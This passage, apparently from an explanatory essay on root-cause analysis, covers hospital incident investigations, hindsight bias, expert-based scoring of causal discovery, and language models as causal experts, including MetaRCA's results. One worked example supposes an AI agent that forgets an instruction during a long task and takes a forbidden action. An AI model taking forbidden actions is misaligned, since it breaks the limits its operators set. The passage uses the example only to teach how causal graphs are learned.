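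The second incident doesn't prove that the investigators were wrong about the first. None of the measures described would have kept a second lens out of the room, so the hospital hadn't tested that explanation. It also introduced several measures at once, which would have hidden each one's effect, as in the sycophantic GPT-4o release.

Investigations often lead to weak remedies. According to the summary in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, Kellogg and colleagues (2016) found in *Our current approach to root cause analysis* that the most common were training and reinforcement of existing policy. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement 45% to 70% of recommendations. The recommendations that hospitals don't implement provide no evidence about whether the investigators found the cause.

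The techniques investigators use have had little testing. One of the most popular is "five whys", in which investigators ask why the incident happened, then ask why about each answer. Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, says that its popularity doesn't come from evidence that it works. Each question leads to one answer, so the result tends to be a single chain, even when several causes acted together.

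### Judging with hindsight

Investigators also know how the incident ended. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than people who weren't, whichever ending they had been given. This hindsight bias makes warning signs look more obvious than they were.

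Outcome bias is the related tendency to judge a decision by its result. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

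Studying only failures makes hindsight bias worse. Suppose staff skip the double check in 40% of all cataract operations, and skipping it doesn't affect the risk of implanting the wrong lens. Investigators will still find a skipped check in 40% of the wrong-lens cases, and it will look like a cause every time. Agreement between investigators, like the agreement between HFACS coders, doesn't protect against this bias if they all know the outcome.

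People who label failed runs of AI agents have the same problem, but developers can measure it with little effort. They could mix in successful runs, remove the ending from every log, and ask reviewers to find the decisive error in each. If reviewers also find one in half of the successful runs, many of the errors they labeled decisive in the failed runs were probably harmless too.

### What investigators can do that algorithms can't

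Peerally and colleagues still call these investigations promising and recommend professional investigators and more analysis across incidents. Patient Safety Solutions' *Forget Brexit* (2016), a newsletter for hospital safety staff, accepts most of their criticisms but says these investigations are probably the most important way a hospital learns.

Investigators' main advantage is that they can ask questions nobody thought of before the incident. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation* describes investigations in long-term care that combined records with interviews. In one example, a relative had noticed swelling and dark urine before a resident's heart attack. An algorithm can't use an observation like that unless the dataset already has a column for it.

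Investigators can also reconstruct a mechanism and check each step separately. In the Tempe crash, they learned that Uber's software had disregarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, and they could see why that mattered without data from many similar crashes. This works best for machines, because investigators can inspect their designs. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of investigations in community mental health, reports that such investigations rarely find root causes and may be unsuited to rare, complex events such as suicide.

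Evidence that the investigations reduce harm is harder to find. Britain required clinical teams to investigate every hospital-acquired bloodstream infection with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* calls this a cornerstone of the country's successful campaign against MRSA. But the campaign included other measures, so its success doesn't show how much the investigations contributed.

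### When experts supply the right answer

Many tests of causal discovery count an algorithm as correct when it agrees with experts. If the experts are right about 70% of incidents, an algorithm that is always right will score 70%, while one that copies the experts will score 100%.

Showing experts a finished graph has a similar problem. In *Learning debiased graph representations from the OMOP common data model*, researchers asked specialists to rate graphs learned from cancer-registry data. The specialists found this difficult without a correct graph for comparison, so the researchers showed them one made by hand from the literature. The specialists then rated the learned graphs below the handmade one, but their ratings may partly measure how closely the learned graphs resembled it.

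Injected faults and replay avoid this circularity because the answer comes from an experiment. *CAMO* (2026) scores a whole graph the same way when nobody knows the true one. The researchers write 12 interventions for a simulated society of AI agents, each changing one mechanism. Many are placebos that should have little or no effect. They run each intervention several times to see which ones change the outcome, then check whether the graph ranks those above the placebos.

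In a live system, the nearest equivalent to replay is to apply a fix to a randomly chosen half of the users, wards or servers. If the fix halves the failure rate, the trial needs about 70 incidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many is feasible for blocked actions in a busy AI service but not for wrong lenses in one hospital. As with replay, a successful fix wouldn't necessarily identify the root cause.

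### Giving an algorithm expert knowledge

Experts can help an algorithm without drawing the whole graph, by requiring some arrows and forbidding others. Suppose long tasks fill up an AI agent's working memory, a full memory makes it forget an instruction, and forgetting the instruction leads it to take a forbidden action:

long task → full memory → forgotten instruction → forbidden action

PC can find the three lines but not their directions. There is no collider, so four graphs fit equally well, one starting from each variable. An engineer's constraint can rule some of them out:

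- If the engineer requires the arrow from long task to full memory, only the true graph remains. Reversing either of the other arrows would create a collider or a different starting point, and neither would fit.
- If the engineer forbids an arrow from forbidden action to forgotten instruction, three graphs remain. The constraint is correct but much less useful.
- If the engineer wrongly requires an arrow from forgotten instruction to full memory, two graphs remain. In both, a full memory causes long tasks, so one mistake has produced another.

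An experiment can reveal the engineer's mistake even when the data can't. In a controlled test with a known graph, *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) recovered every arrow after adding records of interventions. Adding the same number of observations instead left six lines without a direction.

An arrow that the program is required to include also can't count as a finding. *BriDGE the gap* compares a researcher's graph with one learned from a randomised experiment, but the program has to include arrows from the treatment to the intermediate variables, so their presence in the learned graph is not evidence for them.

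Some newer methods choose which arrows to ask an expert about and allow for wrong answers. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) found that asking more questions of an expert who is right 90% of the time improved the learned graph, and that choosing the questions carefully worked better than choosing them at random. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) also got good results on graphs of 20 variables, and tested experts who were unreliable or biased about the direction of arrows. But both studies used simulated experts, and in the second the program's initial guesses were noisy copies of the true graph. Real engineers may share a wrong theory, in which case asking more of them won't help.

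### Language models as experts

A language model can answer thousands of such questions cheaply, but a good score may only show that the answers were in its training data. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Asia, a small textbook graph of lung disease. Given the graph's name and its variables, a language model reproduced every arrow. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.93 for a language model used for causal discovery on Asia.

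They then used four graphs published after the model's training data ends. Their hybrid method lets the language model draw arrows first, stops PC from deleting them, and has PC find and direct the rest. The F1 scores were:

| Graph | PC alone | Language model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the lungs | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
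| Covid-19 complications | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The combination did best on all four graphs, although no method worked on the last one, which has 63 variables. But the true graphs again come from experts. The Alzheimer's graph includes any arrow that at least two of five specialists drew, and the specialists disagreed substantially. A language model's score therefore measures how closely it agrees with the experts.

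Srivastava and colleagues also tested the hybrid's arrows against the data and removed some, which lowered the scores. But as they describe the procedure, it removed the arrows with the smallest p-values first, and those are the ones the data support most strongly. So the lower scores aren't good evidence against letting data overrule a language model.

A language model's accuracy about a causal relationship seems to depend heavily on how often the relationship appears in its training text. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) found that models were more accurate about relationships that appeared more often. Well-known relationships might simply be easier, so they also invented 100 relationships between nonsense words, such as "blaonge", and inserted each into training documents up to 1,000 times. Accuracy again rose with repetition. Models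 may therefore be less accurate about a failure mechanism that first appeared in last week's release, because nobody has written about it yet.

But recall isn't the whole explanation. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that GPT-5-nano could reproduce the Asia graph almost perfectly but showed little or no memory of four others. *DMCD* (2026) found no sign that its method, which combines a language model with statistical tests, relied on memorised graphs. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (Prasad and Obeid Guzman, 2026) reports better results than standard algorithms on several datasets, using only two sequences of events at a time. Such input is closer to the log of a single incident than to a table with thousands of rows.

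Language models are particularly bad at distinguishing direct causes from other connections. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 openly available models about every pair of variables in six published graphs. This is how often the models wrongly said that one variable directly caused the other:

| True relationship | Called a direct cause |
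|---|---|
| Indirect cause | 40.0% |
| Reversed (the second causes the first) | 36.0% |
| Neither of these | 28.2% |

In at least three quarters of these mistakes, the model gave a confidence of 80% or more. The errors produce many false arrows because most pairs have no arrow between them. If 20 of the 462 possible arrows in the bed-fall study were real, an error rate of 28% would produce about 125 false arrows.

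Larger models did better on five of the six graphs. The largest had only 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may make fewer mistakes. Asking the same question in five ways and keeping only the arrows that at least four versions supported removed 45% of the larger models' arrows and raised the share that were correct from 25% to 33%. Kumar and colleagues recommend treating a model's answers as soft evidence that data can overrule. The hybrid with PC does not treat them this way.

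### Combining all three sources in MetaRCA

Liang and colleagues' MetaRCA combines a language model's knowledge with incident reports and monitoring data. Its graph describes types of component rather than individual services, so it can be reused on different systems. For example, an arrow might run from slow queries in any database to slow replies from any service that uses it.

A language model proposes the arrows, and each starts with a belief of 0.5. The program then looks for support in 563 of China Unicom's fault reports and in causal discovery results from 614 public failure cases. It adds the support into a total, L, and converts it to a belief:

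$$\text{belief}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}.$$

A new report adds 0.5 to L and a new result from a discovery algorithm adds 0.05, so one report counts as much as ten such results. Five new reports raise the belief to 0.92, compared with 0.56 for five new discovery results. Evidence loses half its weight about every 139 days. No evidence can lower a belief below 0.5, so a bad suggestion from the language model stays in the graph until live data contradict it.

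When a failure occurs, MetaRCA applies this graph to the components behaving abnormally. It lowers an arrow's weight if the two measurements it connects aren't both abnormal or don't move together, and deletes the arrow if the weight falls below 0.3. It then traces the remaining arrows back from effects to causes.

MetaRCA ranked the right service in its top three for 88% of the 59 failures at China Unicom, 29 percentage points more than CIRCA, the next best method. It scored 82% on identifying the exact measurement at fault, a lead of 48 points. The failures all happened after the period the fault reports cover, so the answers weren't in the reports MetaRCA learned from. But engineers at the same company labelled the failures, and if engineers there tend to blame databases, MetaRCA will have learned the same bias from the reports.

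The injected faults don't have this problem, and MetaRCA's lead is smaller on them. It ranked the right service first in 66% of failures on Online Boutique and 75% on Train Ticket, ahead of CIRCA on both. On Sock Shop it did so in 79%, behind CIRCA's 86%. Of the public failures used to build MetaRCA's graph, 375 came from these same three applications, so they weren't new systems for it.

Liang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. These are the shares of the China Unicom failures for which the right measurement was in the top three:

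| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82% |
| Without causal discovery results | 76% |
| Without incident reports | 72% |
| Without either | 70% |
| Without live weighting and deletion of arrows | 56% |

Causal discovery helped diagnose three or four more of the 59 failures, and the reports helped with about six more. Without either, the language model's suggestions and the live data still scored 70%, about twice CIRCA's 34%. This probably works because most of the system is made of standard parts, such as MySQL databases, whose failures people have described online for years. A company building a new kind of AI agent would have to find out how much a language model knows about the agent's failures, which it could do by injecting some.
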